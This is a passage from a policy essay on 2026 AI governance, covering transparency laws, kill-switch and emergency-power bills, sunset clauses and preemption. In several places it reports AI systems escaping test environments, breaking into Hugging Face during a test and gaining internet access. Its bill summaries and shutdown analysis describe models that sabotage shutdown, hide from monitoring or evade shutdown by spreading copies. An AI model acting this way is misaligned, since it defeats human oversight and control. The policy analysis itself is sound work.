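| September 2026 | Senate negotiators discuss a power to block releases |

The summer's incidents added urgency. In the release from Rep. Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited a model's escape from its test environment "just this week." In September, ten House members called the incidents "warning shots" and asked House leaders to act, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026).

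But several of the stricter ideas came earlier. The printed FRONTIER Act is time-stamped the morning of July 22, less than two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, shows that the June draft already included independent verification. Months before that, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Sen. Blackburn's office, had proposed a duty of care for foreseeable harm to users. The incidents may explain some late changes. In a later release from Rep. Trahan's office, one supporter of the bill praised seven weeks of revision that had closed gaps and added "new teeth".

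The state laws shaped what Congress wrote. The FRONTIER Act uses SB 53's compute threshold, its figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, and almost the same clause on models that deceive their developers. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also proposed in June that Congress turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. Borrowed wording makes a bill quicker to draft, but it does not show that SB 53 persuaded anyone to support stricter rules.

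Rising capabilities are another plausible cause of binding limits. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered compulsory review of new models after the Mythos announcement, then chose a voluntary framework. On June 12 the government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. This binding limit followed a company's own announcement, and no transparency law led to it. The voluntary framework may also have become stricter since then. By October, Conner (2026) was describing it as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

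Much of the text most likely came from the state laws, while the urgency came from Mythos and the summer's incidents. This is enough to reject the strongest version of the substitution argument, that legislators consider the matter settled once a transparency law has passed. A milder version could still be true, in which Congress would have gone further or faster without the state laws.

Comparing states before and after the July incidents, which became news everywhere at once, would provide better evidence. If support for strict rules grew faster in California, New York and Illinois than in similar states without transparency laws, that would suggest the laws had helped. But three states are too few for a firm answer, and they may have passed the laws because concern about AI was already higher there.

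If legislators justified stricter rules with facts from compulsory reports, the light laws would deserve some of the credit. The September letter instead cited attacks that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. Continued progress on stricter bills after the incidents fade from the news would point to a lasting coalition, while a loss of interest would suggest that legislators had mainly been reacting to events.

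Researchers could also repeat the carbon-tax experiment on AI policy. They could tell a random half of a sample about SB 53, then ask everyone whether the government should license frontier models. With about 350 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 60%.

### Laws that tighten by default

Legislators can make transparency rules less likely to replace binding limits by writing the next step into the first law. A review date alone does little because the legislature need not act on the review, as with SB 53's yearly review of its definitions. A stronger provision would put the reviewing agency's recommendations into effect after 90 days unless legislators rejected them.

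A law can also include a stricter duty that begins later unless legislators repeal it. Illinois has done this with its audit requirement, and the one dropped from SB 53 would have worked the same way. But companies can oppose a delayed duty from the start, so this design may make the first law harder to pass.

The default matters because legislatures often fail to act. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a legislature will pass any AI bill in the year after a review. A stricter rule that needs a vote then has at most a 20% chance of taking effect, while one that takes effect unless legislators repeal it has at least an 80% chance.

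Those odds would be the same if the danger turned out to be small. A duty that tightens automatically is a binding limit with a delayed start, and people who want to wait for evidence have good reason to treat it as one. To keep the first law low-regret, legislators could let an agency postpone the stricter duty for a year at a time if it published evidence that the duty was unnecessary. Those who wanted to keep the rules light would then have to produce the evidence. Legislators could instead tie the stricter duty to a trigger, but the trigger would be only as reliable as the tests behind it.

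The easiest safeguard may be to say plainly how little a light law does. In the last of the carbon-tax experiments, the researchers told some participants that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions. Of these participants, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of people who had considered the nudge first without this information. Support for the nudge itself hardly changed. A transparency law could similarly require an annual public statement of the dangers it does not address, such as a model that meets every reporting duty and is still unsafe to release.

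## Emergency powers held in reserve

A government that postpones binding limits needs a way to act quickly if a danger appears, because ordinary legislation may take two years. Legislators can create a standby power that officials may use only in a defined emergency. This could shorten the response to days, which would also let the government set its capability triggers later.

A law creating such a power has to settle five questions:

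- **Who declares the emergency?** One official can act fast, but misuse is harder if several have to agree.
- **On what finding?** The law may require that harm has already happened, or only that it is imminent.
- **What may the official order?** The options range from suspending one user's account to shutting down a model everywhere.
- **How long does the order last?** It may lapse on a fixed date or continue until somebody ends it.
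- **Who reviews it?** A court is more independent than the official who gave the order, but usually slower.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It would cover systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power. SB 1047 used a similar figure, but under this bill the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update the definitions every year.

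The table shows how the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) answers the five questions.

| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Who declares? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| On what finding? | That a "covered incident" has occurred |
| What may the Secretary order? | Action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown |
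| For how long? | No limit |
| Who reviews? | The Secretary, within five days of a company's petition; a federal appeals court, if the company asks within 60 days of the order |

A covered incident occurs when a model sabotages an instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, or acts in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, also counts. Read literally, that definition could include a customer-service bot that starts giving refunds to improve its ratings. The proportionality requirement would then be the main protection against a drastic order.

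In other respects the definition is too narrow. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the models left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The printed text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters probably didn't have the incident in mind.

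The bill also requires an incident to have occurred before officials can issue an emergency order. The power sounds preventive in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, where the sponsors describe it as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". But if officials learned that a terrorist group was using an obedient model to plan an attack, they would have to wait until the attack had caused deaths or damage on the required scale, unless they could call the group's use of the model a loss of control.

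The bill may also miss new models. It covers a company that earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If a court read "such technology" as the particular model, a newly released one would be exempt. CISA could correct that when it updates the definitions. Open-weight models are harder to deal with, and Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect them, according to his office.

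A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is about 15% of daily revenue. Paying might cost less than switching off its main product, so the government would probably also need a court order, which the bill lets the attorney general seek.

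The bill's most serious weakness is that it sets no time limit on the order. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary does not reply within five days, the request is treated as refused. After that, only the Secretary or a court could end the order.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, it includes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. This would let officials act before any incident had occurred, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires a covered incident first, though an incident can be covered even if nobody has been hurt. The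 announcement promises due process but gives no time limit for an order and names no court.

A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft gives the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. During those months, the Secretary could halt a model without the evaluators meant to establish whether it is dangerous.

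In October, before the outline appeared, Klaassen and Frazier criticised the push for kill switches in the online journal Lawfare, writing that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act answers the first two questions fairly well, but its definition of loss of control leaves the third open. The two bills also name different officials. If Congress passed both, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a model shut down after the Secretary of Commerce had decided to leave it running. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, adds that the decision would belong to the Trump administration, so support for the power depends partly on trust in whoever holds office.

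### What governments can already do

US officials already have broad powers that they could try to use in an AI emergency, though Congress wrote them for other purposes.

| Law | What it allows | Difficulty in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | The president can make companies give priority to contracts needed for national defence | Better suited to obtaining a product than to stopping one |
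| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | After declaring an emergency over a largely foreign threat, the president can block transactions | The threat may be domestic, and the law exempts informational materials |
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | The Commerce Department can require a licence before controlled technology goes to a foreign person | It may not cover the use of a model that stays on American servers |

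If an American company lost control of a model and it attacked American hospitals, none of these laws would clearly apply. The government would have to ask a court for an order or rely on the company to stop the model.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreign persons inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30.

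The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the report revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not settle the matter. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

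The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security considers the Export Control Reform Act the most likely one, since it lets the department inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about exports to China. But an essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether access to a model counts as a controlled release of technology. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 and told the court that losing access was threatening its survival.

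CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that the order angered Europeans and deprived cyber defenders of tools they were using against attackers. The R Street Institute objects that all software has flaws that need patching, so a government that reacted this way to each flaw could switch off American models repeatedly.

The letter shows that the US government can already shut down a frontier model within hours. But it shut the model down for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving every American user, including any who were dangerous. If the danger had been a model acting on its own, a rule about who could use it might not have helped.

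### The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic

The June letter came during a separate conflict over Anthropic's effort to limit how the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, could use its models. In March the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that businesses using Anthropic's models could no longer work with the department. Officials had historically used the underlying procurement law against foreign adversaries such as China's Huawei. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

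Rozenshtein considers the June letter easier to defend legally than the blacklisting. But the earlier conflict made even a justified order look suspicious. Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. If a written finding and an outside check had supported the order, people could have judged it without guessing at officials' motives.

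### New powers or improvised ones

Winter and Bullock accept that the disasters people fear most, such as terrorists using AI to design a pandemic virus, would call for quick executive action, but they decline to recommend wider emergency powers. In the contract dispute, the government cut Anthropic off from defence suppliers and threatened to make it modify a model. They point out that a president might need to take the same steps in a real emergency, so a law that allows the proper use may also allow the abuse. They suggest, as one partial remedy, forbidding officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

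Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that without a proper procedure, outcomes depend on which chief executive can telephone which cabinet secretary. He would have Congress create an independent review agency and a narrow emergency power, with responses that grow stronger with the danger:

| Problem | Response |
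|---|---|
| A narrow flaw in a model's safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Narrower access and more record-keeping |
| A high-risk ability behind weak safeguards | Temporary restrictions until the company fixes them |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

Under Rasser's plan, the agency would spend 72 hours checking a reported danger before issuing a temporary order. Independent experts would then test the claim, and the order would lapse unless the agency published a written decision within 30 days. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so it could have ended before that decision was due. In a case like that, the 72-hour check would provide most of the protection, and the agency would need skilled staff on call to do it properly. Rasser would build on CAISI, which he says currently has a staff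 of roughly 30.

The worked example on learning first gives a rough idea of how much added risk of misuse would outweigh the benefit of a standby power. With light measures, the government acted in time on 60% of real dangers, and the expected loss was 4.68. If a standby power raised that share to 80%, the expected loss would fall by 1.84, to 2.84. Suppose misuse caused a loss of 8, the same as unnecessary limits. The power would be worth having if it raised the chance of misuse by less than 23 percentage points. If misuse damaged democratic government and caused a loss of 50, the increase would have to be less than four points.

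Only the added chance of misuse counts in this calculation, and that favours Rasser because, after June, the executive has a kill switch even without a new law. But a new law reduces misuse only if it replaces the improvised powers. The Kill Switch Act would leave export controls untouched, so an administration that could not show a covered incident could send another letter. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to restrict an American model on safety grounds.

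### How emergency powers have worked elsewhere

The history of emergency powers supports Winter and Bullock's caution. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Around 40 national emergencies were in force at the start of 2025. Congress can vote to end one, but it needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. In 2019 it voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Most of the long-running emergencies support sanctions on foreigners, so they have harmed Americans less than one might expect from their number. But they show that an expiry date does little to limit a power when the official who holds it can renew it alone.

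The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic institutions were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The crises that led to the declarations may explain some of that difference. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found emergency provisions in nine out of ten constitutions. When they compared natural disasters of similar severity, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, and that human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

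These studies concern powers over a whole country, which can include detention and censorship. An order to stop one AI model is closer to a product-safety order. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019 and kept it grounded for about 20 months without endangering American democracy. But people also use AI models to write, argue and find information, so a government that could switch them off at will would have some power over speech. The cross-country evidence therefore supports short time limits and quick court review, but only weakly supports rejecting every emergency power.

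### Planning without new powers

A legal order is of little use if nobody can carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly and lawfully. Cutting power is the last of six responses the paper describes, each with its own obstacle.

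| Response | Who would act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the system voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of the system's accounts |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or cannot be reached |
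| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | Many companies must act, under untested legal powers |
| Cut the power | Utility or government | Backup power keeps the facility running |

In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so officials might have to search many small sites. Cutting the power would probably fail if a system could move to new computers faster than people could find it. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

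Shutdown systems are common in other industries. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point to refineries and chemical plants, where safety equipment halts a process when conditions become hazardous. Engineers can test that equipment, but Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures that the new AI proposals assume. An attacker who gained control of a model's kill switch could also cut off hospitals and power companies that had come to depend on the model. The Kill Switch Act directs CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to move such users to a backup system or an earlier version.

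Much of the preparation needs no new law. Governments and developers can exchange the names of people who will answer at any hour and agree on what each would do first. Before a crisis begins, agencies can also set up the secure channels that Winter and Bullock recommend. In 2024 CISA ran two exercises with AI companies and other agencies, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. That work mainly concerned cyberattacks involving AI systems. An exercise about a model outside its developer's control would test different contacts and decisions.

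OpenAI has built a company version of a reserve emergency power. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop its most advanced work for days and then restart it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

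A fast shutdown switch does not help if staff see no reason to use it. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff let the test behind the Hugging Face incident continue despite an alert. Companies and governments could therefore practise deciding to stop a model as well as stopping it. Officials could send a developer's night staff an ambiguous alert on a Friday evening, then record how long they take to recognise the problem, reach someone with authority and stop the model.

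## Sunset clauses, preemption and changes of government

A measure is low-regret partly because a government can end it easily, but one that ends too soon may produce no useful information. Suppose California had set SB 53 to expire in January 2028, two years after it took effect. The state's yearly summaries of incidents are due each January, starting in 2027. Legislators would have had to vote on renewal by the autumn of 2027 with only one summary, which could not show whether incidents were becoming more common. If the law had been set to expire after four years, they would have had three summaries before the vote.

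### How sunset clauses and mandatory reviews work

A law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress could have repealed the USA PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers at any time, but legislatures tend to leave existing laws alone. The expiry date forced supporters to find a majority again. A mandatory review is milder because it only requires somebody to examine the law and report by a set date. The law continues whatever the report recommends.

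Temporary laws make up a significant part of Congress's work, according to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He sees them as well suited to newly recognised risks, because legislators decide twice and know more the second time. One example he studied is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed to pay part of any future claims for three years. It has since renewed the programme several times and gradually moved more of the cost back to insurers.

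Kysar (2011) is more sceptical, and argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Unless other measures supply evidence, legislators may know no more when they vote on renewal than they did when they passed the law.

American states have tested the idea on a large scale. McKinley's *Sunrises Without Sunsets* explains that a state sunset law requires a periodic review of why a law or agency should continue to exist. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 36 states had followed by the early 1980s. The reviews took legislators a lot of time, and about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990.

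Texas kept its sunset system and gave it a permanent staff. A commission studies each agency about every 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. These deadlines also give politicians leverage. In 2017 the state's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. He used the delay to force a special session on unrelated subjects, including a bill regulating which toilets transgender people could use.

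### The lapse of a law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a close precedent for a temporary AI reporting law. It lets companies share technical details of cyberattacks with the government and each other, gives them some protection from lawsuits when they do, and exempts what they share from freedom-of-information requests. Congress set the law to expire after ten years.

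| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The law expires, just before a government shutdown | None |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress renews it in the bill that ends the shutdown | January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | Congress renews it in a spending bill, a few days late | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress renews it again | December 11, 2026 |

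The law lapsed even though it still had supporters. Industry groups wanted a long renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) reports that the White House wanted ten more years but some members of Congress resisted.

The deadline also did not lead Congress to improve the law. The February 2026 renewal changed only the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026), and the previous renewal had also left the rest of the text unchanged. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that Congress made the February renewal retroactive. But a company deciding in October 2025 whether to report an attack could not have known that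 its protection would be restored.

Short renewals cause problems even while the law is in force. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) points out that they make it hard for companies to plan long-term or know whether they can rely on the law. A policy specialist at a security company called the renewals counterproductive (quoted in Alger, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, 2026).

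### When an expiry date leads to a review

How legislators prepare for a deadline seems to matter more than the deadline. Texas legislators get a staff report on each agency before they vote. Congress put the cyber law into large funding bills that members had to pass for other reasons, so few needed to discuss what it said. The terrorism programme gave Congress a specific number to negotiate, the share of each claim taxpayers should pay. If one official can renew a power alone, as presidents do with national emergencies, renewal becomes almost automatic.

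An AI reporting law could require a named body to publish an assessment six months before the law expires. The assessment could cover what officials had learned from the reports, which decisions had changed and what compliance had cost. Legislators could still ignore the assessment or renew the law inside a spending bill, but the evidence would already be public.

Legislators also have to weigh the benefit of ending useless laws against the risk of losing useful ones by accident. In the worked example on learning first, light measures reduced the expected loss from 7.24 to 4.68, so losing them by accident would add 2.56 to the loss, while keeping useless ones would add 0.2. To break even, a sunset clause would have to end about 13 useless reporting laws for every useful one it ended by accident. An unnecessary binding limit adds 8 in the same example, 40 times as much as a useless reporting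 duty. An expiry date is therefore more valuable for limits, although an accidental lapse could also do more harm if the danger were real.

For a cheap reporting duty, a mandatory review with no expiry date is probably the better design. But if legislators would pass the duty only with an expiry date, a temporary law is better than no law because it produces more information.

*After the sunset*, an article on temporary legislation, argues that a temporary law can keep influencing behaviour after it expires, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. This implies that a developer might keep publishing safety frameworks for a while if customers and investors had come to expect them. Companies would have less reason to keep sending confidential reports to a state office, because customers and investors don't see them.

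### Executive orders

An executive order is the quickest measure to adopt but also the easiest to revoke. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on their largest models, on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a quarterly reporting rule four months earlier but never finalized it. The order lasted less than 15 months, so the government lost the reporting system before it could collect reports on several generations of models.

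The Defense Production Act, on which the order relied, remained law. A later president could use it to demand similar reports, but would have to start a new series. Trump's successor could likewise revoke Executive Order 14409, Trump's own order on voluntary testing, in January 2029.

### The two testing institutes

Biden's government also set up the US AI Safety Institute, which outlasted his order. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Much of its work has continued under Trump. It has published tests of Chinese models and signed new agreements with American developers.

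Its independence is less secure. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. By November the agency had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

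The centre still asked for public comments on November 24 on a draft about evaluation methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But guidance on how to test is much less useful to legislators than test results. A government can keep a testing body open without sharing the body's findings.

Britain's institute has done better, surviving two changes of prime minister. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Labour won the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, moving the emphasis towards crime and national security. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, by then the Labour prime minister, credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

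On November 29 the institute wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham published the letter the next day and told a parliamentary committee that his government's new position drew on the institute's advice, as well as on talks with developers and other leaders. If Sunak's successors had closed the institute in 2024, it could not have given that warning.

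### State laws and preemption

A new president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override it, because under the US Constitution valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. This is called preemption. It could save companies from following dozens of different AI laws, but it could also leave a gap if Congress blocked state rules without passing its own.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that moratorium. Republicans tried to revive the idea in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not adopt it.

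The administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge these laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted to the extent that they conflict with federal regulation.

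Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both moves and reports the argument of EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law. EPIC's argument about the order is strong, since an instruction to sue is not a law that binds states. The FTC's theory depends more on how courts read existing federal statutes. By late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling that settled the matter.

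Most states were not deterred. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after the president's warning, that states were increasingly regulating AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025, and Illinois passed its law in 2026.

Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination before any court had ruled on the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, relies on giving people notice. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The federal lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had been struggling with the law since 2024, so it is hard to know how much.

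### Temporary preemption and preemption with a floor

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed to block state laws on AI development for three years instead of ten. Their draft would also have put existing federal AI programmes into statute (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

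Preemption that expires after three years has a sunset clause that favours the states. If Congress did nothing more, states would get their powers back, and supporters of a single national rule would have to make their case to Congress again. But at the pace the AI Security Institute measured in February, cyber capabilities would double more than seven times in the three years before states could act again.

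The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, was narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, the July version would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce their general laws, protect children and regulate people who use AI. But those three areas contain most of the early measures that states have tried, so the bill would restrict the laws that produce information.

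Trahan's summary of November 19 proposes "floor preemption" instead, under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, a state could still require reports within 72 hours, but a state law that allowed 30 days would be preempted. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster reports about fewer kinds of incident. A court or agency would then have to decide whether the state law was "more protective". Congress could avoid some of these disputes by requiring that each duty be compared separately, rather than the law as a whole.

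### Postponement in the European Union

Legislators can also postpone a law's requirements without a change of government. The EU's AI Act includes binding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed most of these requirements from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. According to The National Law Review, the amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

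The delay gave regulators time to finish technical standards that companies needed to comply. It was less fair to companies that had prepared for the original date, and it may encourage other companies to wait next time. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which include most of its reporting requirements for frontier developers, had applied since August 2025.

Colorado's law, the EU's high-risk duties and the Commerce Department's reporting rule were all dropped, rewritten or postponed before taking effect. At that stage, nobody is yet receiving reports that they would lose, and companies can still avoid the cost of preparing to comply. Cost may also help explain the pattern, since the Colorado and EU rules required much more of companies than a reporting duty does. Even so, New York's law and Illinois's audit requirement may be more vulnerable to repeal or delay than SB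 53 because neither has taken effect. A government that wants a measure to last therefore has a reason to start the inexpensive parts immediately.

### Britain's choice to seek agreement first

Britain has a respected testing institute but no general law on frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that the institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. A developer does not have to provide a model before release, disclose an incident or act when the institute disagrees with its safety assessment. The committee found ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of legal powers to access models or halt their deployment.

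Burnham set out a different order of work on November 30. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the group's members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

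Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, asked about a British AI bill, indicated that international principles should come first, and that his government has set no timetable. A parliamentary committee on human rights had called for comprehensive legislation in September, and the government replied by stressing the role of existing regulators. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

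Seeking agreement first has an advantage, since the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese and a British law might not bind them. But the G20 summit is in November 2027, and a bill that took two years after that would not become law until after the next British general election, which is due by August 2029. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit. A short bill that gave the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models and receive incident reports would not conflict with the compact, because it would apply two of the four principles in Britain.

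### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, and will take control in January. In mid-November, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) put them at 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, with some races apparently undecided. Democratic control makes a federal law that simply blocks state rules much less likely. Rijo (2026) writes in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upends Republican plans for preemption.

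Winning Congress does not give Democrats control of federal AI policy. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that his administration prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so on WilmerHale's figures Democrats would need the support of 34 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans. The administration also still controls the Justice Department's task force and the FTC's proposed statement.

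Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, is more optimistic about strict rules and expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027. The bill would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and have narrower preemption, and Hashim thinks Trump might sign it. Democrats are divided, though. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, contrasts Sanders and Casar, who want to restrain superintelligence, with a moderate Democrat who calls the debate "pretty devoid of fact".

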